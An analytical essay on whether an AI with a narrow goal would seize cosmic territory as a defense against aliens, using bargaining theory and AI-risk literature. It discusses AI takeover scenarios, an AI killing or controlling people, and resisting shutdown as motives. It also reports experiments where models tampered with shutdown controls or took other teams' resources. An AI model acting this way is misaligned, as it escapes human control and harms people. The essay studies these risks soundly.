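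*w* − *a* and *w* + *b*.

| AI's chance of winning | Least the AI would accept | Most the aliens would concede | Border halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 galaxies | 300 galaxies | 200 galaxies |
| 40% | 300 galaxies | 500 galaxies | 400 galaxies |
| 60% | 500 galaxies | 700 galaxies | 600 galaxies |
| 80% | 700 galaxies | 900 galaxies | 800 galaxies |

A range of deals that both sides prefer to war always exists as long as war brings losses, the territory can be divided finely, and neither side would rather gamble on an even chance of everything or nothing than take a certain half. Fearon concludes that rational opponents fight only when something prevents them from finding a deal or keeping it. He identifies three obstacles: secrets about strength, promises that nobody can enforce, and goods that nobody can divide. He thinks the third is rarely the real cause.

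### Secrets about strength

If the AI and the aliens each believe they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects 700 − 100 = 600 galaxies from war. Together they would demand 1,200 galaxies, but only 1,000 are available, so no border satisfies both. Fearon argues that perfectly rational opponents with the same information would agree on the odds, so the disagreement must come from something that one side knows and the other doesn't.

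Telling the other side how strong you are often doesn't work. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were nearly certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning. Japan had better intelligence and a better army than the Russians realized. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to succeed.

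The speed of light does not necessarily make such secrets a bigger problem. News of the aliens' reserves a million light-years behind the frontier is a million years out of date, but those reserves would also need at least a million years to reach the border. A war in the near future would therefore depend on the forces each side has near the border, where hidden weapons are still a problem.

Delay makes mistakes harder to correct. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's basic model, some players always act aggressively, and others sometimes misread a peaceful act as an aggressive one. If 1% of civilizations are aggressive and observers misread 1% of peaceful acts, about half of all apparent aggression comes from peaceful civilizations. When an observer's mistakes are private, the peaceful side doesn't know that its act was misread, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that a single misreading can start a long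 conflict. Neighbours at a shared border could clear up the confusion in a few years, but distant civilizations might need millions of years.

Software that others can inspect might remove the secrets altogether, but revealing everything can be dangerous. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies agents that can read one another's programs, and gives an example involving two countries. One country doesn't know whether its opponent's army is weak or strong. Inspectors could find out, but they would also learn which of two places is the opponent's weak point. The first country wouldn't risk a sneak attack on a guess, but it would attack if it knew the right place. The opponent therefore refuses the inspection, and if the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, a strong opponent ends up at war.

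The car is the AI's weak point. If the AI disclosed everything, it would prove that it wants nothing else, but it would also show the aliens exactly what to destroy or hold hostage.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is a program that discloses its secrets only to programs committed to playing their part in the agreement, and punishes the others without telling them anything. They prove that agents with such programs can reach any achievable outcome that leaves each agent no worse off than if the rest tried to punish it. They describe this as an upper limit on cooperation, and say that current systems lack the necessary abilities.

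A program received by radio could also be a fake. To know that the AI really runs it, aliens would have to inspect its machines on site. Inspection could work well where two frontiers touch, and the two sides could even build the border guards together. But the aliens would still learn little about the machines at the AI's home, hundreds of millions of light-years behind the frontier.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

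Fearon compares some opponents to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot, because there is no sheriff to enforce it and the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

This is a problem when striking first gives a large advantage. In the 1,000-galaxy example, suppose the AI would win 65% of the time if it attacked first and 35% if the aliens did. The AI would need more than 550 galaxies to prefer peace, and so would the aliens, so no border is stable. If attacking first raised the AI's chances only from 35% to 45%, any border that gave it between 350 and 450 galaxies would hold. And if defenders nearly always win, as Millidge thinks they do between galaxies, practically every existing border holds, even without promises.

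Readable programs could help here too. DiGiovanni and Clifton build on an early result about a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another, even if they meet only once. Two alien civilizations are very unlikely to write identical code, but later researchers have designed programs that cooperate with a wider range of partners.

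A growing opponent is a harder case. Divide time into periods, and let *β* be the value of next period's territory compared with this period's. A rising civilization would win a war with probability *w*₁ now and *w*₂ from the next period onwards, and war costs the declining side *b*. In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks at once if

*β* × *w*₂ − *w*₁ > *b* × (1 − *β*)².

Suppose the aliens find the AI while it still depends on one star and has a 1% chance of winning a war, but they expect that chance to rise to 50% soon. With *β* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.2, the left side is 0.485 and the right side 0.00002, so the aliens attack. Even if the AI let them have all the disputed territory for now, they would gain only one period's worth and get a worse deal in every period afterwards. Patience makes the problem worse, because the loss of bargaining power outlasts the war.

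A civilization is therefore in the most danger if it is found when very young, and an AI whose industry can grow tenfold in two years would look especially alarming. The danger should be smaller when two mature civilizations meet after hundreds of millions of years, since both have probably reached the limits of technology and neither is about to overtake the other.

Fearon points out that a rising state can sometimes avert a preventive attack by giving up the sources of its new strength, though few states would want to. An AI that cares only about a car would lose almost nothing by agreeing never to build more than a garage and its guards, and by letting alien monitors verify that it complies. Its offer would be most convincing if it hadn't already spread over a million galaxies. A paperclip maximizer could offer the same terms only by abandoning nearly everything it wants.

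Outposts too far away to ask for instructions would need the authority to make agreements themselves, and the aliens would have to believe that the other outposts would keep those agreements. They would have less reason to believe this if they doubted that the AI's copies still shared its goal.

Giving away territory can make promises even harder to trust, because whoever receives it becomes stronger and can demand more. Finland refused to cede some small islands to Stalin in 1939 partly for this reason. But Fearon adds that this leads to war only if the smallest possible transfer causes a jump in strength. Civilizations can move a border one star at a time, so the problem would matter only at places of unusual military value.

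### Goods that nobody can divide

An AI that cared only about a car's colour couldn't accept half of what it wanted. It would also strongly object to settling the matter by lottery, which is how Fearon says some mafia bosses have shared out construction contracts.

The aliens probably don't care what colour the car is. They may want the matter in the garage or the nearby star, and the AI can let them have almost all of that. In the formula for the border, a helpless AI has *w* close to zero, so the aliens would concede it any share up to *b*, which is what they would lose by fighting it. If the aliens could turn one of the 10,000-tonne garages in the earlier examples entirely into energy, they would gain as much as the Sun gives off in about two thousandths of a second. An AI could therefore keep its garage by making itself even slightly troublesome to remove.

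An AI that wanted the aliens to leave the whole Solar System as it is would be asking them to forgo a star. That is a much larger request, though still only one star in about 10¹⁸ for a civilization with 10 million galaxies. To keep the star, the AI would have to ensure that the aliens would lose more by attacking than they would gain from taking it.

Neither bargain is possible with aliens who want every object in the universe to be a certain way, or with berserker probes that can't negotiate. An AI known to love one car is also easy to blackmail, because anyone who can reach the car can threaten to repaint it unless the AI hands over its galaxies. An AI with no galaxies has little to hand over, so nobody has much reason to threaten it.

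### What the two sides could trade

Besides avoiding a war, civilizations that reach an agreement can gain from trade. Korhonen appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a partner who is worse at everything is worth trading with, because each side can concentrate on what it does relatively well. He also notes that a civilization able to live aboard starships for centuries must already be good at recycling materials, and could use the same methods at home instead of raiding inhabited systems.

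The principle applies less to civilizations in different galaxies, because shipping goods between them might use up more than the goods are worth. Information is easier to send. Two mature civilizations may know much the same physics, but they would have different histories and biology and would have worked through different long calculations. Each could also agree to respect something the other cares about. Aliens who valued wild biospheres might leave the garage alone if the AI left living planets alone, and neither would have to ship anything.

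The most valuable thing the AI can offer is not to expand. In the earlier example of neighbours 2 billion light-years away, an expanding AI would end up with about 3.8 million galaxies. It wants only one garage in return for staying at home and leaving those galaxies to the neighbours.

A civilization that holds back would have to give up the 3.8 million galaxies first. By the time the aliens arrive, they already have those galaxies and will keep them whether or not they spare the car. Nobody can enforce this promise either, so it works only if the aliens have some reason to reward civilizations that held back.

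### The cosmic host

Such a reason might exist if advanced civilizations shared norms. In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) uses "cosmic host" for whatever beings' preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be civilizations spread over galaxies, superintelligent AIs, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks that a host probably exists, that its members may have developed common norms, and that humanity has moral and practical reasons to build AIs that respect those norms.

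Members might influence places they can't reach. If an AI cares about something in the aliens' territory, and the aliens decide what to do there by predicting how the AI behaves in its own territory, the AI has a reason to behave well before they ever meet. For the car, some aliens would adopt a policy of sparing the small projects of civilizations that didn't grab everything, and an AI that inferred they probably had this policy would stay at home.

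Bostrom suggests that a cosmic host, meaning the powerful beings whose preferences may already dominate the cosmos, would care less about what a new AI's goals are than about how cooperative it is. That might depend partly on how easily its goals are satisfied. He considers human values fairly easy to satisfy, since most people would much rather be certain of using one galaxy than have a 1% chance of using 100.

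It is speculative whether this would protect the car. Most of the ways Bostrom thinks a host could exist involve beings outside our reachable universe, such as inhabitants of other universes or of distant regions of an infinite one. They could neither attack the car nor defend it. He is much less confident about aliens in the observable universe, and says it is arguably not even likely that there are any. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea depends on assumptions about how aliens reason, whether they want to expand and whether advanced minds come to think alike, all of which need better support. An AI would also have to guess the host's norms, because it would have nobody to ask.

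An AI's reasons to expand depend heavily on the content of the norms. Bostrom lists several ways in which a host might weigh its members' wishes, without choosing among them. The AI gains no influence by growing if each civilization has one vote, but it gains influence with every star it takes if each joule of available energy carries a vote or if powerful civilizations count for more. It has a reason to hurry if earlier civilizations have more votes.

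### Whether a deal removes the reason to expand

The same issue arises without any norms, because shares in Fearon's model depend on strength. In the example, the AI's share rose from 400 galaxies to 600 when its chance of winning rose from 40% to 60%. Suppose that this chance equals its share of the two sides' combined resources, and that the aliens hold 3 million galaxies. The AI would need 2 million galaxies for a 40% chance and 4.5 million for a 60% chance. It would therefore gain only 200 more galaxies in the disputed region by acquiring an additional 2.5 million elsewhere.

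That is a poor return, but the main gain is the additional galaxies. An AI that reaches them first and can defend them will usually keep them, because the aliens have no better option than to accept the existing border. An AI that wants as much territory as possible should therefore be more eager to expand if it expects to bargain, since bargaining lets it keep what it took without fighting.

The AI with the car gets what it wants with almost no strength. Whether an agreement could replace expansion depends on the goal:

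| Goal | What the aliens must give up | Could a deal replace expansion? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one movable car red | A garage's worth of matter | Mostly, if they keep their word |
| Keep the Solar System as it is | One star system | Mostly, but the system can't dodge an attack |
| Make as many paperclips as possible | As much as the AI can hold | No, since a stronger AI gets a larger share |
| Stop anyone, anywhere, from painting cars blue | Control over their own behaviour | No, unless they don't care about cars |

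Aliens might break an agreement, so an AI that maximizes the car's chances, and loses nothing by expanding, would want both the agreement and the galaxies. But the agreement makes the galaxies worth less. In the earlier examples, territory improved the car's chances by one percentage point if hostile aliens came, and expansion was worth about 0.2% of *V*. If 90% of those aliens would honour a deal, territory helps only against the other 10%, and the value of expansion falls to about 0.02% of *V*.

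A footprint cost ten times smaller would then be enough to keep the AI at home. Expansion could also put the deal at risk, since aliens have less reason to trust an AI that has taken millions of galaxies than one that has stayed in its garage. If aliens who refuse a deal would be sure to destroy the car of an AI that didn't expand, expanding makes the car less safe once it lowers the share of aliens who would honour a deal from 90% to below about 89.9%.

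## How much the alien threat adds to the case that modest goals are dangerous

The alien threat makes modest goals more dangerous only if it changes what the AI would otherwise have done. If astronomers proved that nobody else exists in the reachable universe, the AI with the red car would no longer have a motive for defensive expansion, but it might still take over the Earth, or even the galaxy.

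The usual case for worrying about AI doesn't mention aliens. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks it into six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. Companies become able to build AIs that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power.
2. They have strong incentives to build them.
3. AIs that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than AIs that merely look good enough to use.
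4. Some of the AIs in use seek power and do great damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control.
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Joseph Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5% in 2021, and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

The alien threat could strengthen the case that modest goals are dangerous by giving more AIs a reason to seek power. If it increased the number of dangerous systems by a tenth, a 10% estimate of the risk from AI would rise to 11% at most. Even that is probably too high, because most AIs that would expand in response to the alien threat have other reasons to expand.

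### Other reasons to take resources

An AI with a modest goal could want more than it has for any of these reasons:

| Motive | What the AI would take | How urgent it is |
|---|---|---|
| People might switch it off or repaint the car | Control over people, factories and computers | Years or less |
| Another AI on Earth might compete with it | As much as it can get before the rival does | Years or less |
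| It is never completely sure that the car is red | More sensors and computers, without limit if they are free | Not urgent |
| One of its many preferences is impossible to satisfy fully | Everything within reach | Not very urgent |
| Aliens might arrive | Territory up to 8.25 billion light-years away | Not urgent for millions of years |

The first two motives are the most dangerous for people because they are urgent and concern the Earth. They can also be much stronger than the motive to defend against aliens. If the AI thinks there is a 5% chance that people will shut it down and neglect the car, that risk is more than 20 times the 0.22% of *V* that territory was worth against aliens in the earlier examples.

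Whether aliens make a difference to expansion depends on the footprint cost. They change the AI's decision only if this cost is greater than the value of all its other reasons for taking territory, but smaller than the value of those reasons and the alien threat together. The next table uses invented figures, apart from the 0.2% for aliens. All are shares of what the AI values:

| AI | Other reasons to expand | Alien threat | Footprint cost | Without aliens | With aliens |
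|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has one preference that nothing fully satisfies | 10% | 0.2% | 1% | Expands | Expands |
| Never stops doubting that the car is red | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.01% | Expands | Expands |
| Dislikes having large effects | 0 | 0.2% | 1% | Stays | Stays |
| Needs the car to stay red for only ten years | 0 | 0 | 0.01% | Stays | Stays |
| Sure of its goal, patient and barely affected by expanding | 0 | 0.2% | 0.01% | Stays | Expands |

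The alien threat changes the behavior only of an AI that is certain it has achieved its goal, cares about the far future, gives up very little by expanding, and has no rivals on Earth. A rival would be reason enough to take the nearby stars, even without aliens.

This last AI must also place some penalty on expanding its footprint. Otherwise, even a tiny doubt about the car would be reason enough to expand, with or without an alien threat. The threat matters when the penalty is small but still outweighs such doubts, and doesn't outweigh a 0.2% improvement in the car's chances.

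These conditions are also hard to meet together. An AI with no rivals on Earth may already have defeated them, in which case the damage to humanity has probably happened. Otherwise, people are still in control and have kept other AIs in check, and they might catch the AI preparing to expand. That risk is part of the AI's footprint cost, which is therefore unlikely to be close to zero.

Carlsmith tries to avoid assuming that an AI maximizes a utility function, but the alien argument relies heavily on that assumption. An AI that pursues its goals only roughly could easily ignore a 0.2% improvement a billion years away and still resist being switched off tomorrow. Thorstad, drawing on work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, argues that showing AIs will seek power in a worrying way requires substantial assumptions about their nature and motivations. The alien argument needs more of these assumptions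 than the ordinary argument does.

Alien competition would also reduce what humanity could lose to a rogue AI. Bostrom's estimates of the stakes count the lives that could exist across the reachable universe if a rogue AI didn't take it. A critic of his book argues in *Cosmic expansion and AI motivation* that these estimates are too large because the AI would probably face alien competition. A commenter replied by citing Sandberg and colleagues' argument that we may well be alone. If the critic is right, and Finnveden's estimate that aliens would reach about 95% of the reachable universe before our probes is roughly correct, humanity would miss out on most of those future lives even without a rogue AI. Anyone who measures the danger of AI by how many galaxies humanity could lose should then worry less about it. This makes no difference to someone who cares mainly about the people alive today.

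### Expanding without harming people

An AI could take Mercury apart and launch probes into space without harming people. It could also harm people without leaving the Earth, such as by killing anyone who could repaint its car.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that even an AI whose goals could be fully satisfied would probably be disastrous for humanity. Its goals might still be hard to satisfy, and it might see people as competitors for the resources it needs. It would also start its work on Earth, and people could build a rival AI. Soares develops two of these points in *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. If the AI surrounded the Sun with collectors, the Earth would freeze. The AI could also burn the biosphere for energy. Soares recalls, though he hasn't checked the figure in years, that the biosphere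 holds about ten times as much energy per square metre as a day of sunlight delivers.

Neither the sunlight that reaches the Earth nor the energy in the biosphere would be much use to an AI that is launching probes. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If the AI left a gap in its collectors to let that light through, the six-hour launch in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would take about ten millionths of a second longer. By Soares's figure, the biosphere would provide as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in ten days, and the project lasts 31 years.

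The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point in reply to Soares. He guessed that killing everyone could increase an AI's resources by only between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Keeping the Earth livable while it built its industry might slow it down by about a month. He thought pollution and heat from rapid industrialization were a more plausible way for people to die than the loss of sunlight.

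Soares also thinks that people who have built one superintelligence could build a rival to it, and that killing them would be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent this. Another participant replied that several superintelligent guards per person wouldn't use much more energy than the people themselves. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use roughly two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output. A trillionth of the Sun's output would provide about 48 kilowatts per person, enough for a comfortable life and many guards.

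But as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, sparing Earth would still use some resources. An AI that gave no weight at all to people would take the extra billionth of what it could reach. They compare this with how humans treat chimpanzees. Many people want to protect chimpanzees, but others want land and wood, and chimpanzees lose their habitat. The comparison is weaker for an AI in space, because the land chimpanzees need is valuable to people, while the whole Earth is a tiny part of what an expanding AI could use.

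Much therefore depends on whether the AI would care about people even slightly. Christiano thinks this is quite likely. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens or respecting gods they don't believe in. Soares answers that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as getting it to share human values completely. He also doubts that a little caring would keep us alive, since an AI that valued something like humans might replace us with something it liked better. Uncertainty is common in this debate. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and another participant lowered their estimate of the chance that it would kill more than 99% of people from 50% to about 20%.

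The causes of death that Christiano considers more likely have little to do with aliens. AIs at war with one another might seize resources from people because getting ahead by a few days could decide who wins. A relatively weak AI might kill people because it had no other way to control them. An AI might also want the Earth in a different state for its own reasons. By contrast, if protection grows with territory, as generously assumed earlier, starting a month later would lower the red car's chances against aliens by about one part in 70 billion.

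### Aliens as a reason to spare people

The possibility of aliens could even protect us. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) might keep humanity alive in case it one day meets other civilizations. Those civilizations might see an AI that destroyed its creators as too dangerous to deal with. An AI that had treated its creators well could offer that as some evidence of restraint, without having to reveal its inner workings.

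This policy is a good bet for the AI with the car. Suppose there is a 22% chance that aliens come, and that they destroy the car unless they agree to leave it alone. If sparing people costs the AI one part in 70 billion of the car's chances, it still comes out ahead as long as sparing them makes aliens more likely to agree by at least one in 15 billion.

The post also discusses several objections. Keeping people alive might take so little effort that aliens would learn nothing from it. An AI could kill everyone and fake the evidence, or keep people alive in miserable conditions while making them look happy. Aliens might not care how it treated us, and some might respect ruthlessness. People could also side with the aliens, which would give the AI a reason to get rid of people early. These objections make the benefit of sparing people uncertain, but it only has to be very slightly positive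 to outweigh a gain of one part in 70 billion. However, if killing people made aliens even slightly more likely to respect the AI, that could outweigh the benefit of sparing them, so an AI would need some idea of what distant civilizations value.

An AI that planned only for consequences it could cause would have the weakest reason to spare us, because it would need to expect aliens to find out what it did. The incentive is greater for an AI that expects similar AIs elsewhere to make the same choice it does. If it kills its creators, it should expect those AIs to kill theirs, and it might prefer a universe full of AIs that show restraint. What those other AIs do would matter little to an AI that cares only about one car.

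### Opposite advice about building AI

People disagree about how to respond to the alien threat. Naudé argues that any advanced alien civilization we meet will probably be an AI, and that it will be dangerous, either because it strikes first or because it wants our resources. He recommends speeding up AI development, keeping economic growth high enough for us to expand into the galaxy, and researching further why we see no aliens.

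He wants to speed up because humanity may need AI to detect and resist alien AI. Without it, he writes, we may eventually face extinction, whereas with it we have at least a small chance of surviving. But this compares building advanced AI with never building it. It isn't a reason to build it sooner, since by the estimate he cites, we would meet an expanding civilization in around 500 million years. Waiting a century would lower our chances against aliens by about one part in 60 million, on the same generous assumption as before. If a century of safety work lowered the chance that our own AI destroys us by even one in a million, the gain would be about 60 times the loss.

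Naudé's case would be stronger if hostile civilizations were already close enough to reach us within a few centuries. However, the games he uses to support a first strike have only two players, so they leave out the unseen civilizations that Dam considers. Nearby watchers would also be a reason for caution, since Lane thinks rapid progress in AI could provoke them. Naudé himself recommends that humanity avoid looking like a fast-expanding civilization, which is hard to reconcile with growing fast in order to expand.

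He also considers whether every civilization eventually builds an AI that destroys it, and says this possibility is a reason to take the danger from AI seriously. It would explain why we see no aliens only if the AIs stayed at home, since expanding AIs would be as visible as an expanding civilization. But if every civilization does meet this end, speeding up would be the worst thing we could do.

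His other two recommendations, economic growth and research on why we see no signs of aliens, don't depend on speeding up AI. Some of his reasons for growth, such as making it easier to reduce carbon emissions, have nothing to do with aliens. The research is useful whichever view is right, and it could show whether the threat deserves any weight in decisions about AI. Naudé calls his paper a thought experiment and accepts that human biases may have shaped its assumptions, since an alien AI might prefer to cooperate with others or avoid them.

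*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* starts from a similar idea, that defenders need to hold space, and suggests that this could be a reason to support a pause in AI development. If defenders aren't safe until they control space and master undiscovered science, it is risky to build powerful AIs before anyone can do either. The post also mentions a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that stops others from building dangerous AI, and ensuring that safe AIs belong to groups that intend to occupy enough space. These suggestions concern hostile AIs from Earth, so they would apply even if there were no aliens.

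### Keeping AIs from thinking about aliens

A third proposal is to build AIs that don't think about distant civilizations, at least until people are extremely confident in the AIs' values and reliability. It was developed for reasons other than defensive expansion. To predict what an alien superintelligence would do, an AI might have to simulate it in detail, and the simulated mind might find a way to take control of the AI. The AI might also conclude that it was probably living in a simulation run by that superintelligence and start trying to please it.

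Another worry is that an AI could be blackmailed without ever receiving a threat. It might predict that a distant paperclip maximizer would do something terrible unless the AI changed its goals, and so change them. And if detailed simulations of aliens were conscious, the AI could harm them just by thinking about aliens in enough detail. Supporters of preventing early AIs from thinking about distant superintelligences argue that we would lose little, because no task we would give an early AI requires such thinking.

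Christiano found the worry about simulated superintelligences unconvincing. He also thought AI safety researchers would damage their credibility by raising such strange concerns without much better support. Yudkowsky replied that the danger applies to an AI that has a lot of computing power but deliberately uses little of it, because a hostile mind inside it would have no such restraint. The AI with the red car is such a system, since its modest goal leaves most of its abilities unused.

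Keeping an AI from ever considering aliens would remove its motive to expand in defense against them, but this would be difficult. A capable AI would naturally wonder why it sees no sign of other civilizations, and its designers would have to stop it from pursuing a question that bears on its own goal. Even if they succeeded, the AI might protect itself against unknown dangers in general and take much the same territory. It would also still have its other motives for taking resources.

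Keeping an AI from thinking about aliens also conflicts with the other ways of dealing with them. Such an AI couldn't detect aliens, as Naudé wants, or spare people in order to impress them. It couldn't follow Bostrom's advice to respect the norms of a cosmic host either, because that requires working out what powerful civilizations elsewhere prefer. But since a century's delay makes so little difference, people could keep their first powerful AIs away from the subject and return to it when they understood the systems better.

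### What experiments have found

As of October 2026, no experiment seems to have found that a model with a local goal, when offered distant resources, wants them as protection against aliens. The prediction that an AI would reason this way rests on theory alone. Three studies come closest to testing it.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team or tampering with the controls that would shut a machine down. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those runs. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, but telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

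This is slightly encouraging for an AI guarding a car. The models mostly broke the rules when they couldn't finish the task otherwise, whereas the alien argument concerns an AI that has already succeeded and takes more resources to be safer. But the tasks were short, and a model that doesn't seek a little extra safety in an office task might still seek it when planning for a billion years.

Xue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *What if LLMs Have Different World Views*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play civilizations with pacifist, militarist or isolationist outlooks. A militarist civilization attacked Earth, the weakest it had found, and said this was necessary for its survival. Xue and colleagues had programmed the militarists to attack weaker civilizations, though they take the results as support for Stephen Hawking's warning against contacting aliens. When communication was delayed, militarists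 facing an equal or stronger civilization prepared for war first instead of attacking at once, which gave their targets time to find allies or arm themselves.

*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a set of exploratory tests from March 2026, comes closest to the subject. ("ECL" is the idea of cooperating with distant agents who reason as you do.) In one part, models chose between human welfare, reducing suffering and following cosmic norms in 30 fictional scenarios, usually with three runs each. Nearly all the models ranked cosmic norms last. Giving them a set of principles that took the cosmic host seriously changed their rankings substantially for some Gemini models and very little for Claude Opus 4.6.

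In another part, copies of a model discussed Bostrom's paper with each other at length. They tended to advise against broadcasting or expanding aggressively, and in favor of developing at home before reaching outward. One Gemini model worried that an AI trained to expect friendly aliens would give away its position in a dark forest. This leaning towards hiding is weak evidence of what an AI with a car to protect would do, because the models were advising humanity in a conversation about cosmic cooperation and had nothing of their own to guard.
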